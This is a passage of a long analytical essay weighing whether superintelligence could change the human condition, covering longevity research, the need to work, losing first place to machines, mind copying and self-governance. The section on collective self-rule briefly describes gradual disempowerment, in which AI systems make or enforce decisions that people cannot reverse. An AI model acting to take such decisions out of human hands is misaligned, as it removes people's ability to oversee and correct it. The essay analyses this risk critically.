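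This is a very strong argument about definitions. A weaver who lost his trade to a power loom might well have said that fast technical change had permanently altered human life, as Kurzweil's definition requires. Shalizi's argument works against people who infer a unique future event from rapid change, unpredictability or impersonal systems, because all of these have already occurred. But his list omits what Good and Vinge cared about most, a mind that surpasses human beings and designs its successors, so a defender of their view can accept everything he says about railways and still expect something new.

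Shalizi's dates are wrong for a change in the human condition. Nearly all of the rise in world life expectancy came after 1918. At that time most of the world's people still lived from farming, and most adults could not read. A peasant in Bengal or Sichuan had felt the effects of the world market, but he still grew food by hand and could expect to bury several of his children. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's claim, divides the change into two stages, one from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns of future life. He describes the rhythm of work today as almost unrecognisable by our ancestors' standards. His dates are more plausible, but they make the transition 260 years long, more than three lifetimes.

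Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also treats industry as a break in human existence, and puts its start at about 1700. Naudé assumes that history had to pass through six very improbable steps before industry could begin, and estimates the date from the spacing between them. The date agrees with the year in which Yakovenko's curve becomes hyperbolic, but the agreement is weak evidence because the estimate relies on only six events, which a researcher chose. An earlier start would lengthen the transition further.

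Industrialisation therefore meets the test's requirement for reach and probably the one for permanence, but it takes too long. People also still age and die, depend on their own or other people's labour, and live on Earth. So far, industrialisation has moved most labour from fields to factories, offices and care homes.

### The rise of cumulative culture

The strongest candidate for a complete change of condition came much earlier, when our ancestors began to learn so much from each other that knowledge accumulated across generations. No one person invented the bow or the canoe from nothing. Roodman therefore starts his economic history after the evolution of language, which he describes as the first new medium since DNA in which an unlimited range of messages can be written. Language changed human life more deeply than farming or industry did, because without speech there would be no promises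 or politics, and hardly anything of what Arendt called action.

This transition cannot have happened quickly, however. Roodman places the development of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which many archaeologists consider late. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), traced ornaments, pigments and long-distance exchange in Africa much further back and argued that people developed these practices gradually, over perhaps 200,000 years. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) found that making stone tools began to take far more steps about 600,000 years ago, and interpreted this as the start of cumulative culture. Even a transition of ten thousand years would have spanned some four hundred generations.

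Cumulative culture also fits the test badly because a break in the human condition requires that there were people before it as well as after it. Creatures without language or accumulated knowledge may not have been people in the relevant sense, so this transition looks more like the origin of the human condition than a change in it. Some philosophers go further and hold that tools formed the human being from the beginning. Vinge's comparison of the singularity with the rise of humankind has the same difficulty. If he is right about its size, those who come after might be no more able to call it a change in their own condition than we are to say what our ancestors lost when they learned to speak.

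The test requires a change to happen within a lifetime because speed matters to the people living through it. This may seem too strict, since it excludes every one of these transitions. But when a change takes ten generations, children grow up in slightly different circumstances from their parents, and customs about work, marriage and inheritance have time to adjust, whereas a change that takes forty years forces people to live under conditions nobody brought them up for. Industrialization would meet a limit of three or four lifetimes, but it still left everyone growing old and dying.

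The transitions have become shorter, from perhaps hundreds of thousands of years for culture to some thousands for farming and two or three centuries for industry. Three cases with uncertain dates cannot establish a trend, so they don't show that the next transition must fit into a few decades, an inference people might also draw from Kurzweil's epochs. Each transition also had a different cause, so the speed of a fourth would depend on what drove it and on how quickly it could reach most of the world's people.

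## Which parts of the human condition could superintelligence change?

After farming and industry, people still aged, still depended on somebody's labour and still answered to human rulers. Superintelligence might change even these circumstances. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a way to tell when such a change would be large enough to matter. He calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

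- The population exceeds a trillion.
- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large share of people surpass today's cleverest human being by more than two standard deviations in mental ability.
- Most people have near-complete control over their sensory input most of the time.
- Psychological suffering is rare.
- Something else has changed that is comparably large or profound.

Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary, but some of its thresholds can be put in familiar terms. People would have a life expectancy of 500 years if one in 500 of them died each year, whatever their age. That is roughly the current risk of death for a forty-year-old American. If intelligence followed the usual bell curve to its far end, the most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. To meet the threshold for intelligence, a large share of the population would need an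 IQ of about 225, and no test can measure scores that high.

Bostrom agrees with Arendt that the human condition can change while human nature stays the same, but their lists only partly overlap. His threshold for life expectancy corresponds to mortality. Control over sensory input relates to what she called worldliness, because people who each chose what to see and hear might no longer share a durable world of things. His threshold of a trillion people could be reached with everyone still being born, working and dying as people do now. Labour, plurality and the earth have no items of their own on his list and could count only under the last one. He also treats the speed of the change as a separate question, whereas the working test requires a break within about one lifetime.

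Mortality, labour and plurality come from Arendt's account of the human condition, and collective self-rule is a form of what she called action. She did not list humans' position as the most capable minds on earth, but Bostrom counts the prospect of losing it among the fundamental questions about humanity's future.

### Mortality

Everyone who has lived long enough has aged. The longest life on record belongs to Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

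The best-known forecast that AI will lengthen human life is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. He imagines an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies. With its help, he expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, including a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. People alive today might then reach "escape velocity", where treatments improve so fast that each passing year adds more than a year to the life people have left. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) helped to popularise the phrase. Amodei says there is no guarantee that biology allows escape velocity.

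He doubts that even millions of geniuses could fit a century of biology into one year, because cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments last months and some human studies last decades. He still expects a tenfold acceleration, because the most important discoveries seem to depend more on talent than on waiting. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He adds that trials go faster when a treatment works well, as with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

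Treatments for ageing are harder to test than COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine trial can end once enough unvaccinated people have caught the disease, but a trial that waited to see whether healthy fifty-year-olds reached 150 would take a century. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurable signs of ageing that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing itself. Stored blood samples can already show which signs predict death in untreated people, but confirming that a drug which improves those signs also postpones death requires waiting to see how long treated people live. Amodei concedes that doctors might double the human lifespan within his ten years without yet knowing that they had done so.

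His claim that a doubling would be "on trend" is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, but a large part of the gain came from saving children, and hardly any children now die in rich countries. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, they expect life expectancy to rise 37 to 52 per cent more slowly than it did for people born between 1900 and 1938. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no generation born by 2000 reaches that average. For Switzerland, Andrade and colleagues trace more than half of the slowdown to death rates among children under five, so most of it has already happened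 and does not depend on guesses about old age.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. In the leading regions, life expectancy still rose by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women in the 2010s. A century at that pace would add about 21 years for men and 12 for women. Even if AI compressed that century into a decade, it would raise life expectancy to around 100. When Amodei repeated his forecast at Davos, he made it conditional on the belief that lifespans would otherwise double in a hundred years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Recent progress suggests that doubling them would take much longer.

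As a rule of thumb, an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years, which is why ordinary medicine extends life so little at old ages. Halving the risk at every age gives an old person the risk of someone eight years younger, and so adds about eight years of life. Cutting the risk by nine-tenths adds about 27 years. To raise life expectancy from 85 to 150 in this way, doctors would have to divide the risk at every age by almost 300.

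In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues concluded that radical life extension was implausible this century unless somebody slowed ageing itself. They studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed sharply since 1990. According to TIME (2024), Olshansky had predicted in 1990 that the slowdown would come early in the new century. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* summarises the team's calculations, which show that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates to fall by 20 per cent at all ages, a much larger cut than the rule of thumb implies. Only about 5 per cent of girls and 2 per cent of boys born now would reach 100.

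Critics accepted the data but objected to the word "implausible". De Grey said that Olshansky and colleagues had given no reason to think breakthroughs against ageing implausible. The biologist William Mair made a similar point in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Between 1990 and 2019 nobody used a treatment designed to slow human ageing, so data from those years could not show whether one would work. The same reply applies to Gavrilova and Gavrilov's *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (2025), which estimates that death rates in different industrialised countries converge at an age between 95 and 100, about the same as estimates from more than thirty years ago. These studies are good evidence that better treatment of separate diseases will not bring lives of 150 years, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence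 could do to ageing.

*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly by estimating how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, the errors that accumulate in the DNA of the body's cells. The model starts with people whose risk of death stays at that of a Swiss thirty-year-old, so half would live at least another 1,759 years. It then adds mutations that kill neurons and heart cells at a constant rate μ. The body barely replaces these cells, so their number falls in proportion to e^(−μt) over time t, and a person dies when too few remain in the brain or heart. When the model includes several organs, the median lifespan is between 146 and 194 years.

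That is close to Amodei's 150 and far below Bostrom's 500. However, Efimov and colleagues deliberately left out the replacement of cells on a massive scale, which a superintelligence might achieve, so their limit is less final than the title suggests. (Replacing neurons would also raise the doubts about survival that Kurzweil's merger with machines raises.)

Scientists have begun to test one way of making cells younger. In June 2026, *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that the first patient had received a treatment that partly resets adult cells to a younger state. According to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026), the trial will include fewer than 20 patients, and the first received the injection in one eye. In October, Life Biosciences (2026), the company behind the trial, reported that three people with glaucoma had tolerated the treatment for 56 days and that two of them did better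 on a visual field test. The trial has no control group, and improving one eye is far from making a whole body younger. According to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, cell reprogramming is unlikely ever to let people live as long as they like, because the body's parts depend on each other so closely that stopping ageing would probably cause serious harm elsewhere.

A lifespan of 150 would fail the working test. Although it would be longer than any on record, people would still grow old and die at the end of a natural span. An end to ageing would pass if most of the world's people received it within about a lifetime. Amodei notes that new medicines usually do reach patients, but he leaves open whether access would be equal.

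### The need to work

People have always had to grow food, fetch water and look after children and the sick. Superintelligence could end this need if it designed and directed robots that did nearly all such labour, but not if the robots replaced only office work.

Machines have already taken over most of one kind of labour within a lifetime. The share of American workers on farms fell from about a third in 1910 to about one in twenty-five in 1970. The others found different work, but about a quarter of the world's workers are still in agriculture. Amodei expects something similar at first. He expects that while AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will become more productive at the remaining 10 per cent, which will grow to employ nearly everyone. He thinks this will eventually stop, once AI is cheap and good enough at everything, but he expects people to keep an advantage for a significant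 time in physical work, which is most of what Arendt meant by labour.

Researchers have a better idea of what people do when they have less need to earn. In a trial run by the non-profit OpenResearch, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' households had earned just under $30,000 a year on average, so the $1,000 payments raised their income by about 40 per cent.

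Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, or roughly eight fewer working days a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount, and the share of recipients with a job was two percentage points lower. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the difference was gone by the second.

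So most people hardly changed how much they worked. But $1,000 a month is too little to live on, and the recipients knew it would stop after three years, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. Lottery winners have more freedom. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned only about 10,000 less a year. Large prizes also left winners more satisfied with their lives, even a decade later. But both groups still bought food and services that other people provided, so neither lived in a world without labour.

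Losing work can be much worse for people who didn't choose it. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Poverty probably explains some of their apathy, so the study cannot show how well-fed people would cope if nobody needed them.

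In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had removed the need for effort of any kind. He distinguishes this from unemployment, in which people still have to exercise to stay fit, practise to play the piano and spend time with their children to raise them well. At the limit of technology, a pill might keep them fit, a change to the brain might enable them to play the piano, and a robot might be a better parent. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, because effort outside paid work would have lost its purpose too.

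Bostrom argues that life could still be good, with intense pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also create artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball only with a club. And some tasks would still require a particular person. If a woman wants her brother at her wedding, a perfect replica cannot take his place. This last case is his best answer, because it makes human effort useful even if machines are at least as capable, but it works only if people continue to care who does things for them. It is hard to say whether artificial purposes could satisfy people for a whole life, since golfers have always had other things in their lives that mattered more than golf.

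If robots did nearly all the necessary labour and most people received what the robots produced, the end of the need for labour would pass the working test, even if people kept working for pleasure. The experiments are evidence only about how people would respond to such a change, not about whether it will happen.

### Being the most capable mind

If superintelligence arrives, people will by definition live alongside another kind of creature that can outthink everyone on earth. No human being has done so before, although most people have always known somebody cleverer than themselves. It is much less clear how this would change people's lives.

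Amodei thinks being surpassed by AI would do little harm to people's sense of meaning. He observes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to trouble them much. He plays video games himself without caring that someone else plays them better. This is true of hobbies, but it is less reassuring for people who have built their lives around advancing a field.

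Professional Go players have already lived through such a change. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even the best human player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated". Most professionals kept playing. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to estimate how much each of 5.8 million professional moves made since 1950 had raised or lowered the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had barely improved for decades, but rose quickly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, so they were doing more than memorising moves that Go programs recommended.

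Machines may also make experts worse. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced AI to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other changes could account for part of the fall. Go players may have fared better because they study with a program and then have to compete without it, whereas the doctors could rely on the AI while they worked.

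Go also has an audience that wants to watch people play. The human "computers" who did calculations by hand for astronomers and engineers had no such audience, and their occupation disappeared. A skill is more likely to survive if people value the person using it as well as the result.

Mathematics may or may not continue to depend on slow human checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. One mathematician checking a manuscript a month would need about sixty years to finish the whole set. Lean removes much of this work, although somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the title.

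William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding of mathematics. If their purpose were instead to find out which theorems are true, machines might replace them as calculators replaced human computers. Thurston wrote that when a computer helped to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were uneasy even though few doubted the result, because they wanted to understand why it was true.

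Thurston also described his early work on foliations, a topic in geometry, where he proved theorems much faster than anyone else. Within a few years, other mathematicians had largely abandoned the field, though plenty of open questions remained. Some warned students to stay out because he was "cleaning it out". He blamed himself in part for publishing results that others found hard to absorb. A machine that publishes hundreds of results at once could have the same effect on many fields, unless it also explains its methods well enough for people to build on them.

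Losing first place would pass the working test almost automatically. It would end something that has held for every human life, apply to everyone at once, and be hard to undo once people knew how to build such machines. It is therefore the easiest of the five changes to predict from superintelligence, but the least informative about how people would live. A farmer might hardly notice it unless the machines also changed her work or government.

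### Separate selves among equals

Arendt's plurality depends on people being both distinct and roughly equal. No two people have ever shared the same past, and even identical twins have their own memories and can surprise each other. People are roughly equal in a basic sense, since each has one body, one life and limited strength.

A superintelligence might undermine them by turning human minds into software. In Bostrom's description, a machine would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, image-processing software would reconstruct its network of neurons, and a computer would run the result. Someone could then copy the mind in minutes or hours, like any large program. If every copy made another each hour, one mind would become more than a trillion in forty hours, which would meet Bostrom's population threshold. In practice, a shortage of computer chips would stop the growth long before then.

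Each copy would begin with all the skills and memories of the original. Unlike a newborn child, it would be new only once it started to live differently from the original, so copying would also change what Arendt called natality.

Vinge had worried that debts and punishment would stop making sense once minds could merge. Voting faces a simpler problem, because someone could win an election by making enough copies of a supporter, as Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A state could limit copies or make them share one vote, but then it would give up either the freedom to have offspring or the rule that each person's vote counts equally. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that designers might create minds with much deeper feelings than ours, whose interests would seem to deserve more weight, so equality could fail even if everybody tried to be fair.

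There is very little evidence that anyone will be able to copy a human mind. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also only a start, since biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986 and nobody has yet used the map to build a simulation that behaves like the whole animal. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but he expects it to take longer than his five to ten years, even with very powerful AI.

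Ordinary AI systems are already easy to copy, but nobody knows how to determine whether they could be persons. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a workspace that shares information across the whole system. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical obstacle to building one. Their method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. Even a conscious system might lack the lasting concerns and the sense of its own life that people usually expect of a person.

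If such systems are not persons, humans will still live only among other humans, however many copies of the systems are running. If they are persons, humans would share the world with minds that can multiply overnight and need not die. That change would pass the working test if most people had to live with these minds as fellow citizens, and it could happen without anyone uploading a human brain. The test therefore cannot be settled until it is known whether the systems are persons, and a superintelligence might be better at persuading people of an answer than at proving it.

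### Collective self-rule

Human beings have always governed human beings, though most people in history have had little say in how they were governed. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. Rulers have also needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and every ruler has been mortal. These facts have given even powerless people some hope of changing their government.

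Superintelligence could remove that hope. A ruler with robot soldiers would no longer need anyone's obedience. Even if nobody seized power, people might hand over decisions one at a time because machines made better decisions, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. In either case, people might also lose the ability to understand what was being decided. Arendt feared something similar in 1958. She noticed that scientists could express some of their findings in formulas but no longer in ordinary speech. She warned that if people could no longer think and speak about the things they were able to do, they would become slaves of their own know-how.

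People can sometimes control decisions without understanding how they are made. Few voters can explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they notice when prices rise and can punish the government. Patients also judge surgeons by results. This kind of control works only if people can recognise the results within a few years and someone else is available to replace an expert who fails. It would work badly for decisions whose effects take fifty years to appear, or for a machine so much better than the alternatives that nobody dared to replace it.

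Amodei hopes that AI will strengthen self-rule. It could help judges be more impartial, tell citizens which benefits they are entitled to, and find common ground between opponents. There is some evidence that AI can help find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with several thousand people in Britain, who discussed divisive political questions in small groups. Participants preferred the AI's summary of their shared position to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. People set the question and could reject the summary, so the experiment shows that AI can assist self-rule where people already have it.

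Amodei writes that if human labour loses its value, AI systems might run a capitalist economy of their own and give people resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward. He offers this as one of several possibilities and warns that each has problems. People in such an economy might be rich and healthy, live longer and not need to work, but they would depend on decisions they did not make. These benefits might even make them less willing to resist the loss of self-rule.

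In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) argue that the loss has begun, because people who rely on algorithms gradually stop using their own judgement. They borrow the term "algorithmic governmentality" from the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy for a society in which human decisions follow models' predictions. Their evidence is weak. One study they cite found less activity in parts of the brain when people wrote with ChatGPT, but we can infer little from this about whether citizens can govern themselves. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also acknowledge that test scores in several rich countries began to stagnate or fall before most people used AI.

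A loss of self-rule would pass the working test if no group of people, including rulers, could reverse the most important decisions about their common life. Humanity as a whole has never been in that position. It could happen within a few decades, and it would be hard to reverse almost by definition. A dictatorship that used superintelligence would be harder to classify. Its subjects might be helpless, but humans would still be in charge, as they were under the pharaohs. It would count as a break only if the dictator's power no longer depended on other people, so that refusal and revolt were no longer possible.

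| Condition | How superintelligence might change it | Strength of the evidence | Result of the working test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Treatments slow or stop ageing | Good that ordinary medicine will not be enough. Very weak that anyone can stop ageing | A lifespan of 150 fails. An end to ageing passes if most people receive it within a lifetime |
| The need to work | AI directs robots that do nearly all labour | Good for single kinds of labour. None yet for all of it | Passes if most people share in what the robots produce |
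| Being the most capable mind | Follows from the definition of superintelligence | Strong in Go. Growing in mathematics. None for all intellectual tasks together | Passes as soon as superintelligence exists, but may change little in daily life |
| Separate selves among equals | People live as, or among, minds that anyone can copy | Very weak for uploads. Nobody knows whether AI systems could be persons | Undecided. Passes if such minds are persons and most people live with them as fellow citizens |
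| Collective self-rule | Machines make or enforce the main decisions | Weak. Small experiments show that AI can help groups to agree | Passes if no group of people can reverse those decisions |

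## Is there a fixed human condition for technology to break?

The working test is whether a change would end something that has held for every human life, which assumes that some things have. Several philosophers doubt that people have a fixed condition, because tools and customs have been changing them since before they were fully human. If so, superintelligence might be only the latest of these changes. Others think people share something that technology could damage and that they ought to protect.

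### Tools have always shaped people

The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan gave the classic account in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65). He argued that when our ancestors began to walk upright, their hands were freed from walking and could use tools, their mouths were freed from grasping and could be used for speech, and their brains developed along with these changes. People then moved one ability after another out of their bodies, a process he called exteriorisation. Flint edges did the work of teeth and nails, animals and engines replaced muscles, writing stored memories, and automatic machines repeated movements that workers used to make by hand.

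He expected the process to continue. In the second volume, published the same year as Good's paper, he wrote that people would have to get used to being less clever than their artificial brains, just as their teeth are weaker than a millstone. But he feared that people who no longer worked with their hands would lose part of their ability to think.

In *Technics and Time* (1994), the philosopher Bernard Stiegler drew the more radical conclusion that people never had an original nature for tools to alter. To make this argument, he retold the Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives claws, fur and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and skill for them. On his account, children inherit genes and also objects and records that preserve the experience of the dead, and they could not become human without these objects and records.

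Andy Clark makes a similar claim about individual minds. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark concluded that human minds have always incorporated tools and that brain implants would continue this practice. *In Search of the First Cyborg* (2024), an episode of the Sapiens podcast, extends the idea to people who wear clothes and live in buildings. Under that definition, Neanderthals who wore furs were also cyborgs, so the word doesn't help distinguish them from people with computers in their brains.

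Kyounga Kwon uses Leroi-Gourhan's theory to argue that the first singularity took place in the Palaeolithic, when technology stopped merely extending the body and began to develop by its own dynamics. Brains stopped growing, while tools and symbols diversified at an accelerating rate. On this view, AI would be a second singularity in the same history.

Kwon's evidence includes shaped hand-axes and the pigments in ritual burials. But the oldest known hand-axes are about 1.7 million years old and the oldest known burials with pigment only about 100,000, so they can hardly mark the same threshold. Brains also grew by roughly half between those dates. Kwon may be right that tools led to more tools and changed their makers, but this happened as slowly as the rest of cumulative culture. Researchers at Nagoya University (2024) found that even the supposed revolution in culture 50,000 to 40,000 years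 ago was more complicated than the name suggests.

The comparison with AI has a larger problem, because earlier tools did not set goals or do research. A hand-axe cannot design a better hand-axe, and Otto's notebook contains only what he decided to write in it. Markets and bureaucracies arguably already pursue ends no individual chose, but they are made of people, and until recently a person had to think of every improvement to a tool. If AI systems did most of the inventing, tools would still shape people, but people would no longer invent most of those tools.

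The long history of tools is also a poor reason to expect little change. If tools can shape people as deeply as Stiegler thinks, a far more powerful one might change them further. Farman (2022) observes in *Transhumanism* that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, often say both that people have always evolved with their tools and that machine intelligence will make human beings obsolete. Robert Ettinger, who popularised the freezing of bodies for later revival, wrote in 1989 of "a discontinuity in history" with mortality on one side and immortality on the other. Such a break is compatible with a long history of evolving with tools, since a very old process can have a sudden result.

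Even if Stiegler is right about human origins, the end of ageing would still be a break in the human condition, because people grew old and died both before and after the invention of writing and the steam engine.

### Is the turning point a misunderstanding?

Weiss begins with two issues of the magazine *Wired* from 2000. In one, the engineer Kevin Warwick planned to connect his nervous system to a computer and called his being human "an accident of fate". In the other, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, feared that robotics and genetic engineering would endanger humanity. Both expected a turning point, but they disagreed about whether to welcome it. Weiss thinks both sides oversimplify human beings, critics by imagining a fixed nature underneath culture and enthusiasts by imagining raw material that anyone can reshape at will.

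His alternative comes from philosophical anthropology, a German tradition that took shape in the 1920s. Helmuth Plessner argued in 1928 that an animal lives from the centre of its own body, whereas a human being can also look at itself from outside, as one body among others. People therefore have to decide how to live, and they need customs, clothes and tools to do it, so artificial things are natural to them. Arnold Gehlen emphasised that people have no fur or claws and few reliable instincts, so they depend on institutions that save them from working out every decision afresh.

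Weiss relies mainly on a later member of the tradition, Michael Landmann, who held that people create culture and culture creates them in return. People always need a culture, but nothing in their nature determines which one. Weiss concludes that the "posthuman" is not a radically new state. People deciding about implants or AI are asking what to make of themselves, as people always have. He also warns that anyone who believes in a complete break may abandon the traditions that could help them choose.

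This warning is sensible, but it is a reason to use the word "posthuman" carefully, not evidence that no break will occur. The same question can also arise in completely different circumstances. Arendt's emigrants to another planet would still wonder how to live, even though their condition would have changed more than anyone's before them.

Landmann's theory even includes something that could break. He described creativity and dependence on culture as permanent features of human existence that need each other. If machines wrote most of the stories, laws and scientific theories that children grew up with, people would still receive a culture but would no longer be its main creators. Human creativity and culture would then depend on machines to sustain each other. This would count under the working test if it happened within a lifetime and affected most people, because every culture so far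 has come from human beings.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that people make a different mistake when they call AI "superhuman" for doing tasks better than we do. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. Bengio describes such AI as beating people at a "vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks. We don't call a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us, or a forklift superhuman for lifting more than we can. In her view, a superhuman being has human qualities to a greater degree, like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as lifting heavy things.

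She is right about the word, and her argument weakens one entry in the list of conditions that superintelligence might change. Whether people would lose their place as the most capable *minds*, and not only first place at intellectual tasks, depends on whether a capable mind has to care about anything. (Vallor is certain that today's systems feel nothing, which is more than the science of consciousness can currently establish.)

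But machines can transform a life without sharing what is valuable in it. A tractor isn't a superior horse in Vallor's sense, since it has none of a horse's feelings. Yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from over 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors took over the work farmers had kept them for. Employers and governments also need people partly for the work they do. If machines did that work better, people could lose income and influence even if the machines lacked everything Vallor values.

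Vallor hopes that AI will instead lead people to rediscover what they care about. She borrows an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who noticed that cooking became a cherished art again after the microwave oven made it unnecessary. This may well happen with teaching or writing. It would be a good way to live under new conditions, but it would not show that the conditions had stayed the same.

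### A core that technology could damage

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), thought people should protect the difference between being born and being made. He took the importance of birth from Arendt. In his view, people can see their lives as their own to shape, and see themselves as equals, only because nobody designed them. A teenager can reject her upbringing and partly undo it, but she cannot do the same with a genome her parents chose to suit their plans. Habermas accepted genetic treatment for severe diseases, since one can assume the child would agree to it.

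Nobody chooses her own genes, so a critic may wonder what a child loses if her parents choose them instead of leaving them to chance. Habermas could answer that genes her parents choose reflect their plans for her, while genes left to chance reflect nobody's. This seems to me a real difference, though a small one if the parents choose something useful in almost any life, such as a good memory.

Habermas wrote about genetics, but his argument would also apply to AI if superintelligence made it easy to design children, or if people could copy minds as software. Nearly everyone so far has had a genome nobody designed. The biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but there are only a few such children. Half of the people alive today are older than about 31, so even if parents designed every child from now on, designed people could become a majority within a lifetime,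 but not for at least thirty years.

Francis Fukuyama defended a broader core in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than the environment. He thought human rights rest on this shared nature, so people who altered it might undermine their claim to equal treatment. But typical traits are not always worth keeping. Violence by young men is common across societies and probably has some genetic basis, but few people would regret losing it. Bostrom responded to such arguments with *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), which argues that nature also gives us cancer and dementia, and that posthuman beings could have dignity too.

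The Catholic Church bases equality on God-given dignity rather than typical traits. In *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), two Vatican departments objected, as Vallor does, to defining intelligence by performance. They also held that a person's worth does not depend on particular abilities. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) describes humanity's choice as between a new Tower of Babel and a city that people build together. According to Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*, he warns against treating a person as a project to optimise and describes dignity as a gift from God that precedes anyone's abilities.

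Transhumanists have a strong reply to anyone who wants to protect a human core. They say the wish to exceed limits is part of that core. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species can "transcend itself" if it wishes. Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement whom Weiss discusses, calls remaking ourselves the fullest expression of our humanity. In the National Catholic Reporter, a Catholic critic similarly complains that the encyclical treats the person as "a finished essence" that people can only preserve.

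The Catholic Church largely accepts that people want to surpass themselves. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) calls this desire "constitutive of human nature", but distinguishes an openness to what lies beyond human nature from a surpassing that would replace or suppress human beings. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), who presented the encyclical's argument in May, says that people can truly go beyond themselves only through grace, meaning God's free help. The dispute is therefore about what could satisfy the desire. Fernández's answer will not persuade someone who does not believe in God. The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation, but uniqueness alone would not show why people should accept their limits.

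A better secular answer is that a wish can be deeply human without its fulfilment being good for people, as the wish for revenge shows. And if striving against limits is central to human life, a technology that removed every limit would leave nothing to strive against. Transhumanists who call this striving central also concede that there is a core, so they need to explain why their own project would not damage it.

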